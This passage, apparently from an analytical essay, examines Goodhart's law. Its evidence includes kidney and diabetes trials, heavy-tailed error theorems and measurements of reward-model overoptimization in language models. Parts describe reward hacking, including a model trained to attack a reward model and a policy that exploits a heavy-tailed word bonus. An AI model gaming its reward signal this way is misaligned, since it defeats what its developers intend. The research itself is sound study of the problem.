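The school can serve as a flat version of this if the true value is a weighted sum, such as V = A + 2B. Raising reading from 2 to 7 takes V from 8 to 13. The school has then reached the limit A + B = 10, so it can raise reading further only by cutting music. At 10 units of reading and no music, V has fallen to 10. But if V = 2A + B, the same path raises V from 7 to 17 and then to 20. The proxy direction is about 63 degrees from the true direction in the first case and about 27 degrees in the second. V starts to fall at this limit only if the angle is more than 45 degrees.

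Karwowski and colleagues tested how often reversals occur in small artificial worlds, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a random reward in varying proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the software optimized the proxy harder. In the rest, the true reward was highest when optimization was strongest. Reversals were less common when the angle was small, as expected from the geometry.

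The 19.3% figure depends on how Karwowski and colleagues generated the worlds and the proxies, and it includes very small declines, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. Still, it shows that an imperfect proxy doesn't always fail at the extreme, because the optimizer sometimes reaches the limit of what it can optimize before anything goes wrong.

Their account also gives a warning sign that depends only on the proxy and the optimizer's movements. When the optimizer hits a side, it gains less of the proxy per unit of distance. In the school, this gain is 1 at first and 0.71 along the limit. The optimizer should stop when the gain falls below its initial value multiplied by the sine of the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. If that angle is 63 degrees, the cut-off is 0.89 and the school should stop at A = 7. If it is 27 degrees, the cut-off is 0.45 and the school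 should continue.

In the experiments, this rule prevented every reversal. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it guards against the worst case. A school that allowed for an angle of 63 degrees when the true angle was 27 would stop at a V of 17 when it could have reached 20. The guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than the assumed one.

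### Raising haemoglobin in kidney patients

Medical targets offer a test outside mathematics and simulation, because doctors can randomly assign patients to stronger or weaker pursuit of the same target. Failing kidneys produce too little erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Many kidney patients therefore become anaemic, meaning their blood has too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. *Erythropoietin Action in Stress Response, Tissue Maintenance and Metabolism* recounts that anaemic kidney patients had more heart disease, and that this association led to several trials that raised haemoglobin with drugs.

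The CHOIR trial assigned 715 patients to a haemoglobin target of 13.5 grams per decilitre and 717 to a target of 11.3. According to *Correction of anemia with epoetin alfa in chronic kidney disease*, 125 patients in the higher-target group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went into hospital with heart failure over a median of 16 months, compared with 97 in the lower-target group. The hazard ratio was 1.34, meaning the rate of these events was about 34% higher in the higher-target group. Quality of life improved by similar amounts in both groups.

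The smaller CREATE trial compared a hemoglobin target of 13 to 15 with one of 10.5 to 11.5. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* reports 58 cardiovascular events in the higher-target group, 47 in the lower-target group and a hazard ratio of 0.78. Since the higher-target group had more events, this ratio must compare the lower target with the higher one. Inverted to compare the higher target with the lower one, as in CHOIR, the ratio is about 1.28, and its confidence interval includes 1 (no difference).

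The largest trial, TREAT, gave one group of diabetic kidney patients a drug to bring their haemoglobin to about 13. The other group got a placebo, and received the drug only if their haemoglobin fell below 9. *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* reports almost no difference in the combined rate of death and cardiovascular events, but a stroke rate 1.92 times as high in the treated group (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 2.68). Strokes occurred in 101 treated patients and 53 on placebo. After these trials, British guidelines lowered the target to between 10 and 12.

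| Trial | Patients | Higher target (g/dL) | Comparison (g/dL) | Hazard ratio, main outcome (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOIR | 1,432 | 13.5 | 11.3 | 1.34 (1.03–1.74) |
| CREATE | 603 | 13.0–15.0 | 10.5–11.5 | 1.28 (0.88–1.89) |
| TREAT | 4,038 | about 13 | placebo, drug below 9 | 1.05 (0.94–1.17) |

Together, TREAT and CHOIR suggest but do not establish that risk falls and then rises as haemoglobin goes up, as the extremal pattern predicts. A high target was about as good as very little treatment in TREAT, and worse than a moderate target in CHOIR. If the two results can be combined, a moderate target should beat very little treatment.

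But the trials can't support this. Each compares only two levels of pressure, and two points can't distinguish a straight line from a curve. Combining the trials requires their patients, drugs and outcomes to be interchangeable, but TREAT enrolled only people with diabetes and used a different drug. Even if they were interchangeable, dividing 1.05 by 1.34 gives an estimated hazard ratio of 0.78 for moderate treatment against very little, with a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 1.04, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

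The harm in CHOIR is uncertain. Its confidence interval nearly reaches 1, and *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression* notes that when the trial began, more patients in the higher-target group had a history of high blood pressure or bypass surgery, and their heart failure was more severe. Pooling the trials gives a similar result: 1.24 times the risk of cardiovascular events at higher targets and no difference in deaths among patients not on dialysis. But the *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that CHOIR and CREATE supply most of the weight, so the pooled figure provides little independent confirmation.

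### Lowering glucose in diabetics

The ACCORD trial applied the same idea to blood sugar. Doctors track it through glycated haemoglobin, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects the average level over the previous weeks. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* starts from earlier observational studies that linked this percentage to cardiovascular disease. The trial assigned 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to a target of either below 6.0% or 7.0% to 7.9%.

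The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after about three and a half years, because 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46). *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* reports a hazard ratio of 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) for the main outcome, which combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The intensive group therefore did no worse on that measure, and perhaps slightly better.

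NEJM Journal Watch reports that severe episodes of low blood sugar accounted for few of the deaths. They were the obvious possible cause, since 16.2% of the intensive group had one, against 5.1% of the standard group.

Comparison with another trial, ADVANCE, suggests that the glucose level alone doesn't explain the harm. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that the intensive groups in both trials reached the same median of 6.4%. Deaths rose by 22% in ACCORD and fell by 7% in ADVANCE, though the fall could easily be chance. If harm depended only on how extreme the proxy became, the two results should have been similar. The ACCORD patients had started at 8.1% and the ADVANCE patients at 7.2%, so doctors in ACCORD had to treat much more aggressively to reach the same level. The patients also differed in other ways, so the trials can't be combined into a single curve for glucose,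 just as trials in separate populations can't be for haemoglobin.

ACCORD also partly tests what happens when optimization pressure eases. After the intensive treatment ended, the median level in that group rose from 6.4% to 7.2%. The hazard ratio for death over the whole follow-up was still 1.19, but that figure includes the deaths during intensive treatment, so it can't show whether the extra risk disappeared afterwards.

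### Whether the correlation was ever causal

A rival explanation for all these results is that the original correlations never reflected cause and effect. Severe kidney disease might cause both anaemia and heart disease, in which case raising haemoglobin to any level would do nothing for the heart. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart. It arises when someone intervenes on the proxy, whereas extremal Goodhart can occur even if the optimizer only selects among existing cases.

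The extremal account predicts that moderate treatment helps and strong treatment undoes the gain, whereas the causal account predicts that even moderate treatment has no benefit for the heart. None of the three haemoglobin trials tested this difference, because none compared a moderate target with little or no treatment. TREAT's result slightly favours the causal account, since raising haemoglobin all the way from the placebo group's level did not reduce deaths and cardiovascular events overall.

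A missing causal link explains why treatment didn't help, but it doesn't explain the extra strokes. Something about the treatment must have done harm, and the drug is a plausible cause. In CHOIR, patients on high doses had more events, but among patients who reached their assigned target, the higher target had no detectable extra risk. The patients who reached their target may have been healthier, because sicker patients respond poorly to the drug and so receive more of it. *Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* concludes that it is still unclear whether the added risk comes from the higher doses, other effects of the drugs or underlying inflammation. If the dose causes the harm, the harm could grow in proportion to it, with no breakdown at the extreme.

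The claim that the correlation was never causal looks weaker for glucose. The intensive group in ACCORD had fewer non-fatal heart attacks (hazard ratio 0.79, 0.66 to 0.95), so lowering glucose seems to have prevented some of the heart disease that observational studies had linked to high glucose. The extra deaths then look like a side effect of the treatment, and the link between glucose and heart attacks may have held even at the lower target.

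*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* goes further and finds that the intensive treatment protected patients once the analysis adjusts for changes in their treatment during the trial. Doctors made those changes in response to low blood sugar and other side effects, so the analysis has to model which patients would have needed them. This gives up some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides, which makes the result weaker evidence than the simple count of deaths.

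The trials are good evidence that pursuing a medical proxy harder can leave patients worse off, but much weaker evidence that a correlation held at lower levels and failed at higher ones. A trial could test this by assigning similar patients to several haemoglobin targets between, say, 9 and 13.5. If the extremal account is right, cardiovascular events would become rarer up to a middle target and more common above it. If the correlation was never causal and the drug does harm, they would become more common from the lowest target upwards.

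## How the distribution of errors decides what happens in the tail

In the hiring example, the applicants with the highest scores were always the best choice because ability and luck both followed normal distributions. With a different distribution of luck, an extreme score might be no evidence of ability. Optimists and pessimists about strong optimization disagree about whether an extreme proxy score (U) usually comes from true value (V) or from error (X). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) takes the pessimistic side, arguing that for general-purpose AI, the plausible default is that strong optimization eventually works against the developer's intent, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

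### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution shows how quickly extreme values become rare. The table compares a standard normal distribution with a Pareto distribution in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

| Value exceeded | Standard normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 64 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 512 |

A normal value that has passed 4 has less than a 1% chance of also passing 5. For the Pareto distribution that chance is 51%, and values above any level x average 1.5x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition. X is heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0,

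e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

So the tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The Pareto distribution meets this condition and the normal doesn't.

Whether a distribution has a light or heavy tail matters when two quantities add up to something extreme. Height has a light tail, so if two strangers' heights total 4 metres, both are probably very tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if their fortunes total £100 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

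### A gain that keeps growing

Let V and X be independent standard normals, with U = V + X. Because V and X have the same distribution, their expected values given U are equal. These add up to U, so each is U/2. An option with U = 6 therefore has an expected V of 3, with a standard deviation of only 0.71. Under best-of-n, expected V grows slowly but without limit, from about 1.8 for n = 100 to 2.7 for n = 10,000 and 3.4 for n = 1,000,000.

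The same symmetry argument works if V and X are both Pareto. Expected V is still U/2, but a typical winner is either nearly all value or nearly all error. A heavy-tailed error is therefore not enough to ruin a proxy; its tail must also be heavier than the value's. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a version of this for independent quantities with power-law tails like the Pareto's. As selection tightens, the correlation between proxy and value among the top scorers approaches 1 if the value has the heavier tail and turns negative if the error does.

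### A gain that disappears

Suppose half the projects a charity considers are worth 10 and half are worth nothing. Its assessors overestimate each project by a random amount that follows the Pareto distribution above and doesn't depend on the project's worth. The charity funds every project whose estimated worth is above a cutoff.

| Cutoff for U | Share of projects above it | Average V, Pareto error | Average V, normal error |
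|---|---|---|---|
| none | all | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 56% | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 50% | 9.99 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,800 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 1 in 85,000 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 1 in 840,000 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 985 million | 5.1 | 10.0 |

The shares in the second column are for the Pareto error. The normal error in the last column has the same mean and standard deviation as the Pareto one.

Raising the cutoff at first removes worthless projects, because few of them have an error large enough to pass. To score above 20, a worthless project needs an error above 20, while a good project, worth 10, needs one above 10. An error above 10 is eight times as likely as one above 20, so eight of every nine projects that pass are good. To score above 1,000, a worthless project needs an error above 1,000 and a good one needs an error above 990. Those errors are almost equally likely, so being worth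 10 hardly helps, and the projects that pass are close to a random sample of all projects. If the errors were normally distributed, being worth 10 would help more as the cutoff rose.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of both results. In the first, V and X are independent and V has a finite mean. X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and its tail is heavier than V's by more than a factor proportional to the cutoff. As the cutoff rises, the expected V among options above it then returns to V's average over all options. The proof splits the options above the cutoff by the size of V. V and X are rarely both moderately large, and V alone almost never reaches the cutoff because its tail is too light. In the remaining options, X accounts for nearly all of the total, and X's tail is so flat that a higher V barely raises the chance of passing the cutoff.

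The second result requires X to have a tail so light that, given X exceeds t, the chance that it also exceeds t + 1 goes to zero as t rises. For normal errors, which meet this condition, that chance is about 1 in 110 at t = 4 and 1 in 15,000 at t = 9. If V is also independent of X and has a finite mean but no upper limit, expected V grows without bound.

An exponential error falls between the two. Whatever level the error has reached, it has the same chance of exceeding that level by another unit, so a good project's advantage stays constant. If the assessors' errors were exponential with a mean of 10, average V would be 7.3 at every cutoff from 10 upwards. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same plateau when true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a power-law error, they find that average true value rises and then falls back to the unoptimized average.

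Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. They gave V twice the standard deviation of X, so that ordinary options differed mainly in value. V kept rising when the error was normally distributed. In five of six combinations with a moderately heavy-tailed error, V peaked at roughly 100 to 1,000 draws and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked near the largest number of draws they tried. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, V never rose much. A trial with ten draws could therefore have shown a sizable gain and no sign of the later decline.

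### No gain is not the same as harm

In the charity's table, average V falls from 9.99 to 5.1, but it never goes below 5, the average from picking at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post that preceded the paper by Kwa and colleagues, has a short proof that optimization is never worse than picking at random if the error is independent of V. Fix the error at some value x. An option then passes the cutoff t only if V is at least t − x. Removing the lowest values of V can't lower its average. This is true for every x, so it is also true on average over all x.

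The name "catastrophic Goodhart" can therefore be misleading. It means that the optimizer has wasted its effort, which is bad if the effort used a lot of resources or if a random option is already dangerous. But V can become worse than it was at the start only if the error depends on the value, and these models assume the two are independent.

### Penalties for moving too far

AI developers often train a language model to produce text that a reward model, a second model trained on human judgments, scores highly. To limit the damage from errors in the scores, they subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model's outputs, P, and the original model's, Q:

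KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. Unlike a quantilizer's cap, which limits how much likelier any output can become, this average can stay small while a few rare outputs become vastly likelier.

Suppose the scores of the original outputs follow the Pareto distribution above, and training moves 1% of the probability to outputs that score over 1,000, which average 1,500. The mean score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. If training instead moves 0.001% of the probability to outputs that score over 1,000,000, the mean again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. For a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, raising the mean by 15 takes a divergence of at least 150.

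Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean as high as one likes and a divergence from the original as close to zero as one likes. They extend the result to language models, assuming that the score depends only on the finished text. If true value is light-tailed, a divergence near zero also keeps its average near the original. So a model can exist with an enormous proxy score, almost no penalty and no improvement in what its developers want. These results don't require V and X to be independent.

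The theorem proves only that such models exist, so training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, which would allow real gains. They did produce the failure once, by adding an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model's score. The language model at first wrote readable text with a few extra uses of the word. Later it wrote almost nothing else, and its score passed a billion. They acknowledge that a cap on the reward would have prevented this.

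With light-tailed, independent errors, the penalty works well. If its strength is β, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. Because U = V + X, this factor is e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), and when X is independent, the second part has no effect on how V is distributed. The policy therefore gets as much true value as it would if it were optimized for V directly. For a standard normal V, the expected value is 1/β, so weakening the penalty always raises it. Kwa and colleagues proved that expected V grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided V has no upper limit.

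### When correlation falls but value rises

A manager might track the correlation between proxy and true value among the options selected so far, and stop when it gets low. With independent standard normals, this would be a mistake:

| Share selected | Correlation of U and V among them | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.71 | 0 |
| top 10% | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| top 1% | 0.30 | 1.9 |
| top 0.01% | 0.22 | 2.8 |

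The correlation falls because strict selection leaves options with nearly the same U, while V still varies by about 0.7 around U/2. Differences in U within the group therefore explain little of the variation in V. The group's average V still rises as selection gets stricter.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore define four cases by looking at value as well as correlation.

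| Case | Correlation among the selected | Expected V as selection tightens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | rises to its maximum | Pareto value with a heavier tail than the error |
| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum | independent normals |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some level short of its maximum | the charity's projects |
| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum | a dependent error, below |

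El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "strong" to mean a negative correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. The charity's projects fit that definition but count as weak under the newer one. Among projects that score above 100, the worthless ones average 150 and the good ones 145. This is because a worthless project needs a larger error to pass 100, and with Pareto errors, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it. Within this group, a higher score therefore makes a project slightly more likely to be worthless, but the group is still better than a random sample.

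El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule from a model in which value is evenly spread and error follows a power law. If proxy and value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't carry over to other distributions. In their example where value also has a power-law tail and the correlation is about 0.99999, selection becomes counterproductive only at about the top 1 in 4 million.

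### When the error depends on the value

All the reassuring results about V so far assume that the error is equally likely to make good and bad options look better than they are. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption, first by letting V and X be jointly normal with any correlation. The outcome is still benign as long as V varies more than X.

The second example is strong. V follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and large errors are likely only when V is small. The chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail, and the average V of options with errors above x is also 1/x^(b−1). Options with errors above 10 therefore have an average V of 0.01 with b = 3 and 0.001 with b = 4. Once the cutoff for U is so high that almost every option that passes does so because of a large error, the lighter-tailed error lowers average V more, because a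 large error is even more reliable evidence that V is tiny. At a cutoff of 30, average V is about 0.001 with b = 3 and 0.00004 with b = 4.

At extreme cutoffs, the lighter tail does damage faster if pressure is measured by the score cutoff, but not if it is measured by the fraction selected, because the lighter tail also makes large errors rarer. An optimizer that selects the top one in a million ends up with an average V of about 0.000001 in both cases, though the cutoff is about 1,000 with b = 3 and 100 with b = 4. With milder selection, the lighter tail does less damage. Among the top 1%, average V is about 0.1 with b = 3 but above 3 with b = 4, because many of those selected with b = 4 still qualify because of a high V.

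Light tails alone don't guarantee a gain either. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is a standard normal. The error is normal with a mean of zero and a variance of 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. The proxy U is unbiased at every value of V, and every tail is light. An option can reach U = 6 if V is above 6, which happens about once in a billion draws, or if V is ordinary and the error is large, which happens about once in 800. So nearly all the top scorers have ordinary value.

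Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected V as 0, but the correct limit is 1. Within the noisy band, options near V = 1 need the smallest errors to pass the cutoff, so they dominate at extreme cutoffs. Expected V is 0.32 at a cutoff of 4 and about 0.76 at a cutoff of 20. The main point still holds, because stronger selection can't raise expected V above 1. If the error had a variance of 4 for every V, expected V would instead be U/5 and grow without limit as U increased. Making the proxy perfectly accurate for the best options therefore removes the unlimited gain, because errors can no longer raise their scores but can still raise those of mediocre options.

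A small change turns the stalled gain into harm. Suppose the noisy band runs from −3 to −2, so the proxy is exact for all but about the worst 2% of options.

| Cutoff for U | Share above it | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 43 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 700 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1 in 20,000 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 300,000 | −1.6 |
| 6 | 1 in 2.6 million | −2.2 |

The average starts at 0, rises to nearly 3 and then falls towards a limit of −2. This follows the extremal Goodhart pattern, and it occurs without a resource limit, a heavy tail or bias. An optimizer who had tested selection only up to 1 in 700 would have seen the average improve throughout.

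Such losses have no general limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of value, but a heavier tail where value is lower. In this case, expected value falls without limit as selection tightens.

Wachi and colleagues simulated a milder version with a safety filter. The filter passes common safe responses, which have a true reward of 0.8, and rare unsafe ones, which have a true reward of 0.2. The scorer's errors have a heavier upper tail for the unsafe responses. The average true reward of selected responses that pass the filter falls from 0.786 with one sample to 0.200 with 8,192, because the highest-scoring response is then almost always unsafe.

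The charity assessors' errors are unlikely to be independent of the projects they assess. A worthless project may have a more persuasive application because it has no results to describe. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a faulty thermometer, but much less reasonable for a judge whom the options can influence.

### What the tails of real reward models look like

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured how scores were distributed in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the chat model's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's.

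They then searched for inputs that Starling scored unusually highly. The highest-scoring input got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the chat model would almost never write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score, at a KL divergence of 13. A heavy tail would instead allow enormous gains at a small KL divergence.

The scores are only indirect evidence, because they show the tail of U, while the theorems about selection concern X. Kwa and colleagues argue that it would be unusual for U to be light-tailed if X were heavy-tailed. They also note that earlier experiments found that true quality fell under strong optimization of similar models. If the errors are light-tailed, the most likely explanation for this decline is that error and value are dependent.

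Later work suggests that the tail changes under optimization. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a language model to attack a reward model through its input tokens, a heavier upper tail appeared. The attacked model's score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model, which is only a stand-in for true quality, rose and then fell. The experiment shows why a sample of ordinary text may be a poor guide to the tail, since a trained optimizer doesn't keep drawing from the same distribution.

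Zhang and colleagues also tested a penalty based on Rényi divergence. Like the cap in a quantilizer, it discourages making any single output much more likely, even if that output is still rare. They prove that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, the average proxy score under this penalty stays bounded at any given level of divergence. In their experiments with this penalty, the second model's score rose and levelled off instead of collapsing.

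Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found a wide range from light to heavy. Their figures aren't comparable with those for Starling because they rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy if many responses score close to the maximum. Still, because tails vary so much between prompts, one measurement pooled over all of them could miss the prompts where strong selection is riskiest.

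### Why moderate data say little about the tail

Rare errors are as hard to measure as the rare harms in a quantilizer's starting distribution. Suppose errors are normally distributed, except that one in a million is enormous. A sample of 30,000 scores has a 3% chance of including an enormous error, so the errors in it would almost certainly look normal. Best-of-n with 10 million draws would include about ten enormous errors.

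Statisticians often use the Hill estimator, which calculates how heavy a tail is from the spread of the largest values in a sample. Hsu and colleagues warn that it is noisy with fewer than 50 responses. More data make it more precise, but only within the range the data cover. Extending the estimate beyond that range assumes that the tail keeps its shape, which is in doubt.

Small errors in measuring the spread of scores can also move the predicted turning point by a large factor. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, whose scores both follow normal distributions. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises with the number of samples and then falls. The wrong answers catch up at roughly:

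n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores, with subscripts c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviations differ by 0.20 instead, n* is about 270,000. A developer who measured the difference in standard deviations with an error of only 0.05 could be wrong about the safe number of samples by a factor of 90.

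Scores alone also can't separate value from error. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit that compares the rank of each proxy score with the true outcome among the top scorers. Using ranks helps because stretching the scale of the scores can make a light tail heavy without changing the ranks or which option wins. But the audit needs labelled outcomes, so someone has to find out how good the top-scoring options really are.

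Maier and colleagues are therefore right that ordinary scores can't locate the breaking point. Their claim that the worst case is plausibly the default is harder to support, because the theorems derive the consequences of particular distributions without establishing how common those distributions are, and independent errors can't push value below its starting level. The optimists' argument has an equally large gap, because a normal-looking sample of scores doesn't show that the rare, large errors raise the scores of good options as often as bad ones.

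## Whether the shape depends on the scale of measurement

Measuring pressure by the score cutoff rather than the share selected can change whether a lighter-tailed error does damage faster than a heavier-tailed one. The shape of every curve of harm against pressure depends on such a choice, because pressure has no natural unit. A developer who uses best-of-n can measure pressure by the number of draws, the logarithm of that number, or how far the chosen outputs have moved from the original ones. These measures space the horizontal axis differently, so harm that rises steadily on one scale can seem to appear suddenly on another.

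### One harm on several scales

The table uses the earlier example of a language model that gives a harmful response once in 10,000 draws, in the worst case for best-of-n, where the harmful responses always score highest. It lists the chance of returning a harmful response, the KL divergence from the original model, and d, the square root of that divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n if no two responses tie.

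| Draws, n | KL divergence | d | Chance of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 3.2 | nearly 100% |

If a developer plotted the chance against n and stopped at 1,000 draws, the harm would look proportional. Plotted against the logarithm of n, the same numbers form an S-curve that stays near zero for the first hundredfold increase in n and later rises 54 percentage points in one tenfold step. The curve looks even steeper when plotted against d, with about 90 of the 100 percentage points gained between d = 2.4 and d = 3.2.

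All of these plots are correct. Any curve that keeps rising without a jump becomes a straight line on some scale (for example, if pressure is measured by the harm it causes), and on other scales a steep stretch can appear almost anywhere. Saying that harm is proportional to pressure is therefore meaningless without specifying the scale.

The spacing of the measurements also matters. If the developer tries only powers of ten, the chance appears to jump from 9.5% at 1,000 draws to 63% at 10,000. Measuring at 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 draws as well gives 18%, 26% and 39%, which shows a gradual rise. A real jump would still appear between two neighbouring measurements, however close together they were.

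### True reward in many small steps

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of this kind. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as optimization got stronger.

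The gold score typically rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas described it well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

R is the gold score relative to the starting model, and d is again the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β come from fitting the data, and β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. If we read the first part of the formula, α·d, as the gain and the second part, β·d², as the harm, the curve looks like this:

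| Draws, n | d (equal to the gain, since α = 1) | Harm, 0.25·d² | True reward, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 2.63 | 0.61 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 3.20 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = 2, or about 147 draws, and returns to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million draws. The curve is a symmetrical arch when plotted against d. When it is plotted against the number of draws, n, the whole rise takes place in the first 0.0006% of the range, reward falls to half its peak by about 314,000 draws, and the remaining decline is long and nearly flat.

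The shape of the harm depends even more on the scale. The harm is proportional to the KL divergence, d², at exactly 0.25 per unit. It therefore accelerates when plotted against d, but flattens when plotted against n, because after the first few draws each tenfold increase in n adds roughly 0.6.

Splitting the formula into a gain and a harm is only one way to read it. If the gain were the proxy score, that score would have to equal α·d. Gao and colleagues found that it rose roughly linearly with d, but not closely enough for a straight line to predict it well.

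Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, and its prediction held when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. How strong a test this was depends on the scale, because it went 60 times further in draws but only about 30% further in d. The formula's predicted return to zero at 24 million draws is far outside the range they tested. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw at the low end, where its slope is infinite at d = 0.

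### Comparing two methods of optimization

Doubling d, the square root of KL divergence, from 2 to 4 takes about 160,000 times as many samples under best-of-n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it takes only about twice as many training steps, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. So even if side effects rise gradually with d, a developer could reach a dangerous level by training for twice as long, or could need an impractical amount of computing to reach it, depending on the method.

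KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rises and then falls at much larger divergences from the original model under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Some changes to a model's outputs increase the divergence without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

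They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length in answers that are already far too long. They also warn against extrapolating the formulas to systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, because this might abruptly break the trend.

### What later work confirms

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same curve in methods that have no separate reward model and instead train a language model directly on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. They tried three such methods with seven strengths of KL penalty and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 judge the resulting summaries. Quality generally rose and then fell as the models moved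 further from where they started, though the largest model showed little or no decline under one method.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. Gao's team also gave a quadratic in d for best-of-n, so the data support a rise and fall but don't show which formula describes it. The choice of horizontal scale matters too, since a quadratic fits these results well in d but badly in KL divergence.

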